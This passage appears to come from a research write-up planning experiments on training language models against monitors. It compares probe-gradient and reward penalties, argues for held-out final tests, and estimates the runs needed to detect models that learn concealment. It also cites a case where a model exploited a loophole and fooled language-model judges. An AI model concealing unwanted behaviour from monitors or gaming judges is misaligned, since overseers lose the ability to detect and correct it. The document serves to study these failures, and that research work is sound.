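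| Purpose | settings chosen for a clean explanation alone, and settings chosen with an independent test as well |

The same λ would produce unequal pressure, because a gradient through the probe can lower the score much faster than a reward can. Gao and colleagues' results suggest comparing runs at equal probe scores instead of after equal numbers of steps or at equal KL divergence. The main result would then be how much unwanted behaviour remains in each run at a given probe score.

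The test of that behaviour must stay out of training. If the experimenters use it to set λ, stop a run or choose a checkpoint, it becomes a selection criterion. Comparing settings by purpose would therefore need two independent tests, one for choosing settings and another for the final result.

The final test should also have different weaknesses from the monitor. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43 per cent for the language-model judge used in training and by 30 to 34 per cent for three other judges not used in training. Closing the loophole and running the model's code against the real tests would be more reliable than asking another judge.

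Such an experiment would need many runs. Suppose one method leads to concealment in 10 per cent of runs and another in 40 per cent. With ten runs of each method, the typical result would be one case of concealment against four, and a difference at least that large would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the methods were equally risky. The experimenters would need more than 30 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
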